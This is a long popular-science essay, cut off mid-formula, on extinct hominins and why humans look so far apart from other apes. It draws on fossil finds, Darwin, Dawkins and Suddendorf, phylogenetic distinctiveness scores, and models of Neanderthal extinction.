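# Extinct Human Relatives and the Apparent Gap Between Apes and Humans

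## The extinct relatives between chimpanzees and humans

Modern humans look sharply separate from every other animal. Their nearest living relatives are chimpanzees and bonobos, which are equally close to them, and no wild ape speaks, cooks or farms. The human line split from the line leading to chimpanzees and bonobos in Africa roughly six million years ago, and for most of the time since, there were other species with traits between those of apes and modern humans. At least a dozen lived on the human side of the split. Most of them walked upright, many made stone tools, a few had brains as large as a modern human's, and all of them died out. Biologists since Charles Darwin have concluded that humans seem so far from other animals largely because the species in between are gone.

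### The family tree

Anthropologists call any species on the human side of the split a hominin (many writers on AI say "hominid" instead). The table lists the main groups with the approximate ages of their oldest and youngest known remains. Fossils are rare, so most groups probably arose earlier and died out later than these dates.

| Group | Where | Years ago |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Ardipithecus* | East Africa | 5.8 to 4.4 million |
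| *Australopithecus* | eastern and southern Africa | 4.2 to 2 million |
| *Paranthropus* | eastern and southern Africa | 2.7 to 1 million |
| Early *Homo*, including *Homo habilis* | eastern and southern Africa | 2.8 to 1.5 million |
| *Homo erectus* | Africa and Asia | 2 million to 110,000 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | Africa and Europe | 600,000 to 300,000 |
| Neanderthals | Europe and western Asia | 400,000 to 40,000 |
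| Denisovans | Siberia and eastern Asia | at least 200,000 to perhaps 30,000 |
| *Homo naledi* | South Africa | 335,000 to 236,000 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | Flores, Indonesia | at least 100,000 to 50,000 |
| *Homo luzonensis* | Luzon, Philippines | at least 67,000 to 50,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | Africa, then worldwide | 300,000 to the present |

The earliest part of the tree is the least certain. *Sahelanthropus*, known from a skull about seven million years old found in Chad, may or may not belong just on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. *Ardipithecus* more clearly belongs on the human side. The australopiths, which include *Australopithecus* and its heavy-jawed relative *Paranthropus*, came later. They walked on two legs and had brains not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. "Lucy", the famous partial skeleton from Ethiopia, belonged to a species that lived about 3.5 million years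 ago, according to The New York Review of Books.

The genus *Homo* appeared while australopiths were still alive. *Nouvelles découvertes à Ledi-Geraru en Ethiopie dont un nouvel australopithèque* (Christian, 2025) reports Ethiopian finds between 2.6 and 2.8 million years old that include both a new australopith and an unidentified *Homo*. *Homo habilis* is the best-known early member of the genus. *Le plus complet et le plus ancien squelette fossile d'Homo habilis* (Christian, 2026) describes its most complete skeleton so far, which is two million years old and comes from Turkana in Kenya. According to the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf (2013), three genera of hominin were alive at about that date, each probably with several species. The count may be too low. SciTechDaily's *A 3-Million-Year-Old Fossil Is Turning the Story…* (2026) describes new work on the Taung Child, a South African australopith,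 that suggests the early tree was more diverse than anthropologists had assumed.

*Homo erectus* was the first hominin with the longer legs and shorter arms of an animal adapted to life on the ground, according to Nield's *New Fossil Confirms a Human Ancestor Appeared 200,000 Years Earlier Than Expected* (2026). It also lasted longer than any other hominin. The Chinese Academy of Sciences dates it from about 1.9 million to 110,000 years ago, a span roughly six times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. IFLScience's *Oldest Ever Homo Erectus Fossils Dating To 2 Million Years Old* (2026) moves the start date back to two million years ago.

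Larger-brained species dominate the last million years. *Origin of our own species pushed back by half a million years* (Davis, Natural History Museum, London) sets out the conventional account. *Homo heidelbergensis* was living in Africa and Europe by 600,000 years ago, and gave rise to the Neanderthals in Europe by 400,000 years ago and to *Homo sapiens* in Africa by 300,000 years ago. The Denisovans, an Asian population, branched off from the Neanderthal line some time in the last half-million years. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Live Science's *1 million-year-old skull from China holds clues to the origins of Neanderthals* dates the Denisovans' disappearance to around 30,000 years ago, but this is uncertain because so few remains have been found.

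Hominin brains did not simply get bigger over time, as three small late species show. *Homo naledi* had a brain close in size to an australopith's and was alive around 300,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* already existed. *Homo floresiensis*, the "hobbit" of Flores, stood about a metre tall. *Homo luzonensis* is known only from a few teeth and small bones. Both island species were still in the region when *Homo sapiens* first arrived, according to Curnoe, Sauffi and colleagues (2025), in *A Late Pleistocene archaic human tooth from Gua Dagang (Trader's Cave)*. Popular accounts often date the hobbits' survival too recently. Suddendorf wrote that they were alive 40,000 years ago, and a review of his book in Scientific American said 30,000, but later dating of their cave put the youngest bones at about 60,000 years old and the youngest stone tools at about 50,000.

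### Denisovan skulls and disputed dates

Geneticists first read Denisovan DNA in 2010, from a finger bone in a Siberian cave. For the next fifteen years anthropologists knew the Denisovans mostly by their DNA, and nobody knew what one looked like. In June 2025, as Scientific American's *First Near-Complete Denisovan Skull Reveals What This Ancient Human Cousin Looked Like* reported, Beijing geneticist Qiaomei Fu and her team identified the "Dragon Man" skull from Harbin, in northeastern China, as Denisovan. The skull is at least 146,000 years old, and in 2021 another team had made it the basis of a new species, *Homo longi*. Fu's team got no DNA from the bone or the attached tooth, but they recovered fragments of 95 proteins. One sequence was identical to a Denisovan version and differed from those of Neanderthals and modern humans; two further matches were weaker. The proteins alone would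 have been weak evidence, but a chip of hardened dental plaque then yielded mitochondrial DNA, which passes down through mothers. Its closest match was to Siberian Denisovans from about 200,000 years ago. The skull has a heavy brow and held a brain as large as a modern human's.

A different method also suggests that the Harbin skull is Denisovan. In *Candidate Denisovan fossils identified through gene regulatory phenotyping*, Mishol, Herzlinger and colleagues (2025) predicted Denisovan anatomy from differences in how genes switch on and off, then looked for skulls that fit. Harbin was among the three closest matches. Another was Kabwe 1, a Zambian skull that most anthropologists classify as *Homo heidelbergensis*, which illustrates how unsettled the species labels for this period are.

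More Denisovan fossils followed in September 2026, from Bianfu Cave in Yunnan, southwest China. The excavators had over 60,000 bone fragments, too many to test, so they sorted them by shape and ran protein analysis only on the promising ones. Xinhua's *New fossil discovery in SW China offers insights into ancient human evolution* (2026) reports two skull fragments and the first known Denisovan forearm bone, between 134,000 and 167,000 years old. The forearm bone has a large upper joint like a Neanderthal's, but its overall shape is closer to a modern human's. Hawks (2026), in *New Denisovans from China's southwest*, notes that the three previously known Chinese sites formed a triangle with sides of more than 2,000 kilometres. Denisovans were spread over a subcontinent, but nobody knew they had existed until 2010.

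The Yunxian skulls, from a riverbank in central China, are a much less secure case. Geneticists use the differences between two lineages' genomes to estimate when the lineages split. *Neanderthal and Denisovan Glutamate Dehydrogenase 2 Evolution and Clinical Significance* gives an estimate of about 553,000 to 589,000 years ago for the split between the line leading to modern humans and the line leading to both Neanderthals and Denisovans. Its estimate for the later split between Neanderthals and Denisovans is 400,000 to 440,000 years ago.

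In September 2025, *The phylogenetic position of the Yunxian cranium*, by a team that included Chris Stringer of the Natural History Museum, proposed a very different timetable. The team studied Yunxian 2, a badly crushed skull about a million years old that anthropologists had usually called *Homo erectus*. They used CT scans to correct the distortion, compared the result with more than 100 other fossils, and placed the skull on the *Homo longi* branch, which includes the Denisovans. If the placement is right, the Denisovan line had already split off a million years ago, and the other splits must also have happened earlier than thought. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Reconstruct a Million-Year-Old Skull and Suggest It Could Rewrite Our Timeline*, the team dates the last common ancestor of Denisovans and modern humans to 1.32 million years ago and the Neanderthals' split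 to 1.38 million years ago.

The geneticist Svante Pääbo objected that the shape of such skulls carries too little information to settle how they are related, let alone when their lineages split. The skull analysis also pairs Denisovans with modern humans, which conflicts with genomes showing that Denisovans and Neanderthals are each other's closest relatives.

Then, in February 2026, Christopher Bae of the University of Hawaii and his colleagues revised the age of the skulls by measuring aluminium-26 and beryllium-10 in quartz from the layers that held them. Cosmic rays create both isotopes in rock near the surface. Production almost stops once sediment buries the quartz, and because the isotopes decay at different rates, their ratio gives the time since burial. Live Science's *Homo erectus skulls found in China are almost 1.8 million years old* reported an age of 1.77 million years, and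 Bae's team classes the skulls as *Homo erectus* after all. The University of Hawaii (2026) presented the result as a sign that hominins spread across continents earlier than scientists had believed. Stringer replied that such an age would put Yunxian "completely out of sync with the rest of the fossil record". If the skulls were both that old and Denisovan, the Denisovans would have branched off before almost every known large-brained hominin lived, so one of the two claims is probably wrong. Until somebody extracts DNA or protein from a skull of this age, the genetic dates are safer to use. The dispute matters less to the apparent gap than it might seem, because even a split 1.38 million years ago is less than a quarter of the way back to the common ancestor with chimpanzees.

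### A bush, with some branches grown together

Almost none of the groups in the table evolved into the group listed below it. Neanderthals lived alongside modern humans and did not turn into them. *Paranthropus* shared Africa with early *Homo* for more than a million years and left no descendants. Davis calls this whole arrangement a "thicket". Chimpanzees are not an earlier stage of human evolution either, since their line has been evolving for exactly as long as the human one. Darwin had already warned readers not to picture the common ancestor as a living ape.

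Some branches also interbred after they had split. Most people without sub-Saharan African ancestry carry about 1 to 2.4 percent Neanderthal DNA, and Asians and Pacific islanders carry between 0.1 and 6 percent Denisovan DNA. Live Science's *Scientists discover 2 new 'ghost' lineages that contributed DNA to modern humans* describes a July 2026 study that detected DNA from two more extinct populations in living people's genomes. One left DNA in everyone alive today, and the other dates back nearly two million years. No one has matched either population to a fossil.

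An intermediate lineage is an extinct hominin population whose brain, behaviour or both lay between those of the common ancestor and those of modern humans. Because the hominin family tree has many branches, such a lineage need not be anyone's ancestor. The direct ancestors of modern humans would be missing today in any case, because they evolved into something else. The gap exists because the side branches died out. Those relatives might otherwise have survived with an older kind of body and mind.

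### Darwin, Dawkins and Suddendorf on the missing relatives

Darwin made the extinction argument in chapter 6 of *The Descent of Man* (first published in 1871), when, by his own account, nobody had found a connecting link between humans and apes. He began by comparing two insects. The female scale-insect attaches herself to a plant, sucks its sap and never moves again, while ants build, post sentries, keep aphids as livestock and capture slaves. Darwin thought the mental difference between these two was greater than that between a human and the highest other mammal, yet no naturalist puts them in separate classes. Other living insects fill the range between them, but no living species fills the range between humans and apes, which Darwin explained by the extinction of the intermediate forms. He added that similar breaks separate the orangutan, the elephant and the platypus from their relatives,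 and that such breaks depend "merely on the number of related forms which have become extinct".

In the same passage, Darwin predicts in the racial terms of his day that the gap between humans and apes will widen. He expects the "civilised races" to exterminate and replace the "savage races" within a few centuries, and the great apes to disappear too. He places the gap of his own time between "the negro or Australian" and the gorilla, and thinks the future gap will lie between a people more civilised than Europeans and an ape as low as a baboon. This ranking of races is false, because all living people belong to one species and no population is closer to the apes than another. The argument that extinction produced the gap does not depend on the ranking, since it requires only the loss of ape and hominin species.

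This was a good prediction. Darwin noted that geologists had not yet searched the regions most likely to hold the missing forms, and he thought Africa was the most likely birthplace of the human line. Most of the entries in the table above come from later digs there. But his "merely" is too strong, because the width of a break depends on how much the survivors have changed as well as how many relatives died out. In the same chapter, Darwin imagines three lines of descent from one stock, two of which hardly change while the third changes so much that it ends up far from the others. He grants that humans have in fact undergone "an extraordinary amount of modification".

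In *Gaps in the Mind*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (1993) illustrates the argument by asking the reader to imagine standing on the coast of Somalia holding her mother's hand, while her mother holds her grandmother's hand, and so on inland. He estimates that our common ancestor with chimpanzees lived five to seven million years ago, or about half a million generations back. At one yard per person, the line reaches this ancestor in under 300 miles, well short of Mount Kenya. She holds a second daughter's hand with her other hand, and from that daughter a second line runs back to the coast, ending in a living chimpanzee. Anyone who walked up one line and down the other would pass *Homo erectus* and perhaps *Australopithecus* without coming to a sharp break, because every daughter resembles her mother about as much as daughters usually do.

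Dawkins compares this to a ring species. Herring gulls and lesser black-backed gulls look like two species in Britain, but he says a chain of interbreeding populations around the North Pole connects them. Later genetic work found that these gulls do not form a true ring, but his argument does not depend on them, because all pairs of related species were once connected by such a chain, and in most cases the intermediates have died out. He calls the loss of the human intermediates "sheer luck" and uses it to make a moral argument. His essay appeared in a book that proposed extending basic rights to great apes, and he argues that the discovery of one surviving *Australopithecus* population would wreck a system of ethics that gives humans everything and animals almost nothing.

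Dawkins's picture shows that intermediates existed, but not that they were evenly spaced. A chain of mothers and daughters is unbroken however fast a lineage changes. Even if most of what distinguishes humans had arisen in the last ten miles before the beach, each daughter would still have looked like her mother.

Suddendorf, of the University of Queensland, brought the argument into psychology with his book *The Gap* (2013). He surveys six abilities that people often call uniquely human: language, foresight, mind-reading, intelligence, culture and morality. Apes show something of each, but he concludes that humans are set apart by their capacity to imagine scenarios nested inside one another and their strong drive to share thoughts. He argues that other species also evolved such useful traits but went extinct, which is partly why humans look so different from the animals that remain. Human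 ancestors, he adds, may have helped cause those extinctions. The University of Queensland's *Understanding humans' place in nature* (2013) reports his view that the gap may still be growing, less because people are getting smarter than because they are killing off the remaining apes.

Darwin's answer required only intermediate forms of some kind, which have since been found as fossils. Suddendorf's is a stronger claim because it depends on extinct hominins having shared some of the decisive mental traits. The evidence for this is indirect: tools, hearths, burials and genes.

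### Three things called "the gap"

People use the word "gap" for three things: the empty space between living species, the speed at which the ancestors of modern humans acquired their abilities, and the human effect on the planet. The extinction claim bears directly only on the first. If explorers found a living population of *Homo erectus*, a case similar to Dawkins's surviving *Australopithecus*, the empty space would shrink at once, but the other two would not change.

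Psychologists measure this gap when they compare children with apes. In one experiment, which Suddendorf describes in Scientific American's *2 Mental Abilities Separate Humans from Animals*, he and Jonathan Redshaw dropped a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. Chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children tended to hold a hand under only one of the two exits, so they caught the reward half the time. Four-year-olds covered both exits at once. Suddendorf cautions that an ape may fail because it lacks motivation or coordination. Even a perfect version of the test could compare only living species, so nobody knows whether the apparent jump from ape to four-year-old would look gradual if extinct hominins could also be tested.

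Abilities along the human line may have climbed steadily for six million years, or they may have stayed near an ape's level and then shot up. The living species would look the same today in either case. A sudden rise is called a discontinuity, meaning an advance that puts a measure far above its past trend. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress it equals. If a toolmaking score rose by one point every 100,000 years and then gained ten points within a few generations, that would be a discontinuity of a million years. The remains of extinct hominins can show what the trend was, but their extinction does not affect how steep it was. This sense of the gap, as a sudden change over time, is also the one that matters most to writers who argue from human evolution to sudden progress in AI.

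The difference in effect on the world is the easiest of the three to see. Effect means how much a species changes its surroundings, through its numbers, energy use or alteration of land, whereas ability means what an individual can do when tested. *The Gap* reports that humans now have more than seven times the biomass of all other wild mammals combined, a figure repeated in The Conversation's *What separates humans from other animals, including our closest relatives?*, while the great apes survive in shrinking patches of forest. Neanderthals had brains as large as a modern human's but never came near such numbers, and bringing them back would not reduce the human total. The growing human effect on the world may well have helped create the gap between living species instead, if Suddendorf is right that humans eliminated the relatives in between.

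## How extinction widens the distance between surviving species

Biologists compare living species on a dated family tree, whose branch lengths represent time. The time humans and chimpanzees have evolved separately does not depend on what happens to other species, so a branch that splits from the human line and later dies out does not change the distance between them. While that branch survives, it includes a species more closely related to humans than chimpanzees are, and its extinction leaves a gap between humans and chimpanzees where that species had been.

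Any group of organisms can lose its intermediate species in this way. *The ghost of hosts past* (2021), a paper on parasites, describes how surviving species become more isolated on the evolutionary tree as their relatives die out, and how this can distort what biologists observe. For example, a hypothetical louse that once lived on five related host species would look like a specialist after four of them died out, even though the louse itself had not changed.

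### Isolation on a small tree

Evolutionary distinctiveness is a standard measure in conservation of how isolated a species is. *Mammals on the EDGE* (Isaac, Turvey and colleagues, 2007) introduced it to help decide which endangered animals to save first. A species' score is the sum of L/N for every branch on the path from that species back to the root of the tree, where L is the branch's length and N is the number of living species descended from it (*The EDGE2 protocol*, 2023). A branch with ten living descendants therefore adds a tenth of its length to the score of each, and a branch with only one adds its full length. Scores are measured in millions of years.

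A tree with three living lineages can show how extinction changes the score. In this tree, humans and chimpanzees split 6.5 million years ago, with bonobos counted in the chimpanzee lineage, and gorillas split from both at the root, 9 million years ago. Humans are the only living species descended from the last 6.5 million years of their branch, so they get all 6.5. The 2.5 million years before that led to both humans and chimpanzees, so each gets half, or 1.25. Humans and chimpanzees therefore score 7.75 each, and gorillas score 9.

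Suppose the Neanderthals had survived, having split from the modern human line 0.6 million years ago, which is close to the genetic estimate. The branch that belongs to modern humans alone would shrink to 0.6 million years. Humans would share the next 5.9 million years with the Neanderthals, which adds 2.95 to the human score. The oldest branch would have three living descendants instead of two, which adds another 0.83. The human score would then be about 4.4, so the loss of this one relative raised it by about three quarters. The chimpanzee score rose only from 7.33 to 7.75, because the extinction happened on the human branch.

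The dates in this example are round numbers, and newer estimates change the result slightly. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025), which compared the genomes of six ape species, puts the human–chimpanzee split at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago and the gorilla split at 10.6 to 10.9 million years ago. With these dates, humans score between 8 and 8.6 today and would score a little under 5 if Neanderthals were still alive.

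Evolutionary distinctiveness is not the same thing as the age of the split from the nearest living relative. For humans that age jumped from 0.6 to 6.5 million years when the Neanderthals and Denisovans died out, which is an elevenfold increase, while the score did not even double. The two measures can come apart completely. Isaac and colleagues give the example of two three-toed sloths, the pale-throated and the brown-throated, which share an ancestor just over a million years old. Each is very nearly the other's twin, yet both score 20.4, because the pair sits at the end of a long branch with few other survivors. The median mammal scores 7.86 and the platypus, the most isolated mammal of all, scores 97.6. (The human score of 7.75 cannot go straight into this comparison, since the small tree stops at gorillas and a full one would add something for every older branch.)

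### Where a surviving Neanderthal would stand

A tree of this kind measures time in years, which is only a rough guide to how different two animals are. Converting years into a difference in a trait, such as skull length or the score on a memory test, takes a model of how traits change. The simplest is a random walk, which statisticians call Brownian motion. The trait moves up or down by a random amount in each stretch of time, regardless of its earlier moves. The chapter *Introduction to Brownian Motion* in the textbook *Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* compares this to the movement of a large ball that a stadium crowd pushes from all sides.

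Many of the random moves cancel out, so the trait moves away from its starting value more slowly than it would if every move went the same way. The variance, a measure of spread, grows in proportion to time. The typical distance is the square root of the variance, so it grows with the square root of time. *Practical Guide and Review of Fossil Tip-Dating in Phylogenetics* (Heckeberg, Capobianco and colleagues, 2025) presents the model in the same way. Two lineages separated for four times as long will typically differ by only twice as much.

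In a trait that drifts at random, a living Neanderthal would typically differ from a living person by about 30 percent as much as a chimpanzee does (√(0.6/6.5) ≈ 0.30). With the newer ape dates, the figure is 31 to 33 percent. The disputed Yunxian analysis, which put the Neanderthal split at 1.38 million years ago, would raise the 30 percent figure to 46 percent.

The table extends the calculation to two other relatives, *Homo erectus* and *Paranthropus*. Their split dates are round guesses for illustration. The "steady divergence" column assumes that selection makes the difference between each pair of lineages grow in proportion to time. The last column gives the human distinctiveness score if that relative alone had survived.

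| Imagined survivor | Split from the human line (million years ago) | Distance from humans under random drift (chimpanzee = 100%) | Distance under steady divergence | Human score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neanderthals | 0.6 | 30% | 9% | 4.4 |
| *Homo erectus* | 2 | 55% | 31% | 5.1 |
| *Paranthropus* | 3 | 68% | 46% | 5.6 |
| None | – | – | – | 7.75 |

If all three had survived, the human score would be 3.0. Under random drift, they would be spread fairly evenly between humans and chimpanzees, and the apparent gap would disappear. Under steady divergence, all three would fall in the half of the range nearer to humans, and a wide gap would remain between *Paranthropus* and chimpanzees.

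These percentages are averages over many traits, and individual traits would vary widely around them. Under the drift model, nearly one trait in five would differ more between a Neanderthal and a living person than between a chimpanzee and a living person.

Depending on how and when a trait changed, a living Neanderthal could differ from people by anywhere from 0 to 100 percent as much as a chimpanzee does, and the split date alone does not narrow this range. If selection had pushed humans and Neanderthals in the same direction at the same speed after they split, they would differ only by whatever drift produced. A sudden jump gives the most extreme results. If everything that separates people from chimpanzees had appeared at once on the branch leading to *Homo sapiens*, within the last 600,000 years, a Neanderthal would be as far from people as a chimpanzee is. If the same jump had come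 a little before the split, both would have inherited it and the difference would be close to zero.

Random drift is a reasonable starting model for the evolution of bones. *Characterizing the Evolutionary Path(s) to Early Homo* (2014) examined skulls from about 2.5 to 1.5 million years ago, when late australopiths were evolving into *Homo*, and found their diversity largely consistent with random change, though the tests could have missed some selection. *No Country for Oldowan Men* (2019), a paper on the origins of language, cites measurements suggesting that about 400,000 years of drift could have produced the skull differences between Neanderthals and modern humans. *Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* explains that strong selection also produces the pattern of a random walk when its direction keeps changing at random. The model is much harder to defend for mental abilities, because it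 is difficult to believe that an ability such as language arose by drift. The 30 percent figure is best treated as a baseline for judging whether a real measurement is large or small.

### How isolated humans are among living mammals

Extinction has not left humans exceptionally isolated on the evolutionary tree. Such isolation might by itself have explained much of their apparent strangeness. Pavoine, Bonsall and colleagues (2019), in *Mammal extinctions and the increasing isolation of humans*, scored 5,451 living mammal species for evolutionary distinctiveness and ranked them from most to least isolated. Humans ranked 1,332nd overall and 46th among 435 primates. Every order of mammals, including rodents and bats, has at least one species more isolated than humans.

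The team then asked what would happen if the species now in danger disappeared. They deleted species from the tree one threat category at a time, starting with the critically endangered, using the categories in the Red List, the standard international register of extinction risk. Some mammals had no known place on the tree, so the team attached them at random within their families, repeated this several hundred times, and averaged the results.

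Removing only the critically endangered species, which include gorillas and orangutans but not chimpanzees or bonobos, moved humans up to 991st of 5,138 mammals. Removing the endangered species as well, including chimpanzees and bonobos, moved humans up to 158th of 4,456. With every threatened species removed, humans ranked 81st of 3,785 mammals and 6th of 157 primates. The primates that ranked ahead of humans in every run were two lemurs and a tarsier, all very distant relatives.

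How isolated humans become depends heavily on which species die out. Pavoine and colleagues shuffled the threat categories among the other mammals and repeated the deletions. Losing the same number of species at random left humans at around 1,024th on average, instead of 81st. Humans would become isolated because all the other great apes are in danger, and few other mammals stand to lose so many of their close relatives at once. Even so, the team found no general tendency, across the mammals or the primates, for closer relatives of humans to be at greater risk. There may have been such a tendency among hominins, if modern humans competed hardest with the species most like themselves.

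Pavoine and colleagues left extinct species off the tree, so the human rank of 1,332nd already reflects the loss of other hominins. If the tree included Neanderthals, humans would be less isolated and rank lower. But nearly all the other species in the list have also lost relatives, so the ranking fairly compares survivors with survivors. Although humans are more isolated than most mammals and most primates, more than 1,300 species are more isolated than humans, and people do not regard most of those species as a separate kind of being.

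Extinction therefore better explains why no living species is intermediate between humans and chimpanzees than why the two differ so much. Time alone cannot explain the size of the difference either, since some other animals separated from their nearest living relatives just as long ago but differ from them less.

### Other species with equally old gaps

The Asian elephant is the closest match to the human case. Its nearest living relatives are the African elephants, but a closer relative, the mammoth, is extinct. Rohland, Malaspinas and colleagues (2007), in *Proboscidean Mitogenomics*, sequenced mitochondrial DNA from an American mastodon between 50,000 and 130,000 years old and used it as an outside reference point to date splits within the elephant family. They estimated that African elephants split from the ancestors of Asian elephants and mammoths about 7.6 million years ago, and that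 Asian elephants and mammoths split about 6.7 million years ago. *Genetic variation at hair length candidate genes in elephants* repeats these dates.

Those dates are uncertain. *Bayesian Inference Under the Multispecies Coalescent with Ancient DNA Sequences* (2024) used DNA from the cell nucleus and dated the African split to 5.5 million years ago, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 11.3 million. *Genomics Reveals Distinct Evolutionary Lineages in Asian Elephants* (2025) assumes a date of 7.7 million years to calibrate its other dates, so it is not an independent check. The best estimates still fall on either side of the human–chimpanzee split.

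The Asian elephant and its nearest living relative are separated by about as many years of evolution as humans and chimpanzees, yet both are easily recognizable as elephants. The mammoth's extinction left only a narrow gap between them because neither line has changed much in outward form since they split.

Much older gaps can also go unnoticed. The monito del monte, a small marsupial from the forests of Chile and Argentina, looks like a mouse to most people, but it is the only living member of its order. Pavoine and colleagues estimate that about 63 million years of evolutionary history would be lost with it.

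Humans differ from these cases in how much they changed in the time available. *Accelerated evolution increased craniofacial divergence between humans and great apes* (2025) measured this for skulls by comparing their shape across the living apes and humans and estimating how fast each branch had evolved. Humans had the fastest rate in nearly every region of the skull, and had accumulated about twice as much change as a model of constant, neutral evolution predicts. The exception was the back of the braincase in males, where gorillas had changed faster because of the large bony crests that adult males grow. The comparison uses living species, so the extra human change would exist whether or not any intermediate species had survived.

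Comparisons of brain size also need to account for how species are related. Some researchers have plotted brain size against body size for all primates and measured how far humans fall from the trend line. One study found the human brain only 10 percent heavier than expected. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019) argues that this method wrongly treats every species as an independent data point, although close relatives resemble each other because they inherited the same traits. To test whether humans are unusual, researchers have to measure how much change took place on the human branch and how long it took.

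In plants, researchers have measured both the loss of intermediate species and the divergence of the surviving groups. Clark, Hetherington and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of phenotypic disparity in the plant kingdom*, recorded 548 traits for 248 living species, from single-celled algae to flowering plants, and plotted the species so that similar ones lay close together. The main groups formed separate clusters with large empty regions between them. When the team added 160 fossil species, many landed in the empty regions, along the branches that join the living groups. Some of the gaps between living plants therefore exist because intermediate species died out. But the largest distances, such as those between algae and land plants and between conifers and flowering plants, did not shrink. Clark and colleagues concluded that both extinction and real divergence had produced the clusters.

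Plant fossils are usually fragments, so the team had to infer missing traits from better-known relatives. This tends to place a fossil close to its expected position on the tree, and may make the intermediates look tidier than they were. The finding about the largest distances is less affected because it rests mainly on the living plants at either end.

### Three histories with the same ending

The discussion so far concerns how far apart the surviving species are, but comparing them cannot show how they came to be that far apart.

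If chimpanzees score 10 on a test of some ability, people score 100, and their common ancestor would also have scored 10, then the human line gained 90 points after the two lines split. It might have climbed steadily, by about 14 points every million years. It might have risen in three steps of 30 points, at 4 million, 2.5 million and 300,000 years ago, with no change in between. Or it might have stayed at 10 until 100,000 years ago and then risen quickly to 100. The table gives the score each extinct relative would get if it had kept the level its line had reached when it split from the human line.

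| History | Chimpanzees | *Paranthropus* | *Homo erectus* | Neanderthals | Modern humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady climb | 10 | 58 | 72 | 92 | 100 |
| Staircase | 10 | 40 | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Late jump | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Anyone who could see the whole table would know which history was true. But extinction has removed the three middle columns, and the two that remain are the same in every row. Real survivors would have kept evolving after they split, so their scores would be messier than these, but a living *Homo erectus* with a score of 10 or 70 would still rule out many possible histories.

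The statistics of family trees lead to the same conclusion. *Detection of adaptive shifts on phylogenies using shifted stochastic processes* (Bastide, Mariadassou and Robin, 2015) presents a method for finding sudden jumps in a trait from its values in living species. The method can often identify the branch on which a jump occurred, but not where on the branch, because every position gives the same values in living species. It therefore places each jump at the start of its branch. The human branch is more than six million years long, so a jump just after the split from chimpanzees would look the same as one 100,000 years ago.

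Sometimes we can't even tell which branch changed. If humans score 100 and chimpanzees score 10, the human line may have gained 90 points or the chimpanzee line may have lost 90. If gorillas also score 10, a single gain in the human line is a simpler explanation than separate losses in chimpanzees and gorillas. But simplicity doesn't always settle the question, because Bastide and colleagues show that several different sets of jumps can be equally simple and fit the living species equally well.

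Gradual trends are no easier to detect. If selection raises a trait at the same steady rate in every lineage, all living species will have gained the same amount, because the same time has passed since their common ancestor. They would look the same if the ancestor had started with a higher value and the trait had drifted without any trend. *Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* concludes that "we can never find evidence for trends in evolution studying only living species". A trend confined to the human branch would make humans stand out, but a single jump on that branch could produce the same difference.

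The size of the difference between humans and chimpanzees does not show whether it arose suddenly or gradually. Extinct species can help distinguish the two because they died out at different times, and so preserve the state of a trait at different points in its evolution. Heckeberg and colleagues note that random-walk models with a trend cannot be identified from living species alone, but can be once the tree includes extinct ones. For the human line, this evidence comes from dated fossils, and brain size is the trait with the longest fossil series.

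## Why the closest relatives of modern humans died out

The species intermediate between chimpanzees and modern humans may have died out one at a time for unrelated reasons, as most mammal species eventually do. If so, the gap is an accident, and *Homo erectus* might still be alive with better luck. Alternatively, modern humans may have displaced these species because they lived in the same places and ate the same food. Any species similar to modern humans would then have been likely to disappear, leaving humans and other apes looking far apart even if human abilities had evolved gradually.

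Nearly all the detailed evidence concerns the Neanderthals, who disappeared about 40,000 years ago. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) sorts the explanations into four groups that can overlap: low numbers, a changing environment, competition with modern humans, and absorption through interbreeding. Killing by modern humans is a fifth possibility. Any explanation has to account for why Neanderthals, after some 400,000 years in Europe, vanished within about 7,000 years of modern humans reaching the continent's northwest.

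### Competition and violence

According to the competitive exclusion principle, two species that live on exactly the same resources cannot share a region indefinitely. If one of them raises slightly more young on the same food, its numbers grow and less food remains for the other, which eventually dies out even if the two never fight. Species that divide up the food or the land can coexist.

Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, combined dated archaeological sites with simulations of past climate to work out where Neanderthals and modern humans could each live during cold and mild phases. They found that the two groups used similar niches, and they attributed the Neanderthals' extinction to competition. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* adds that coexistence depended partly on how many large plant-eating animals a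 region could support.

Similar niches make competition possible, but they do not show which side had the advantage. Researchers have proposed that modern humans hunted better, ate a wider range of foods or had larger social networks. Each proposal is disputed, partly because evidence of Neanderthal abilities keeps growing.

There is much less evidence for violence. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* notes that nobody has substantiated direct confrontations between Neanderthals and modern humans, and *Living on the edge*, a study of Neanderthal population dynamics, found that violence and disease could explain only local losses. The most suggestive site is the cave of Goyet in Belgium, where somebody butchered and apparently ate several Neanderthals. In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) found that the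 victims whose sex they could determine were women, adolescent girls and young boys. None were closely related, and chemical traces in their bones suggest they came from elsewhere. The attackers could have been modern humans or another group of Neanderthals.

### Small and inbred populations

Neanderthals were probably never numerous. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) cite estimates of 5,000 to 70,000 individuals across the whole range. They tested whether such low numbers could have led to the Neanderthals' extinction without competition from modern humans. To avoid assuming that Neanderthals were inferior, they gave the simulated Neanderthals birth and death rates like those of recent hunter-gatherers. They then simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 individuals over 10,000 years in VORTEX, a program conservation biologists use to estimate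 an endangered species' risk of extinction.

Inbreeding alone rarely led to extinction. If Neanderthals carried as many harmful recessive genes as modern humans do, only populations that started with 50 individuals were at risk. Even if the species had consisted of a hundred isolated bands of that size, each would have had about a one in ten chance of dying out, and the species would have disappeared only if all of them did.

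Low density was more dangerous. In a sparse population people struggle to find mates, so births fall as numbers fall, which biologists call an Allee effect. In the model, the share of women who give birth in a given year is

p₀ × N / (N + A),

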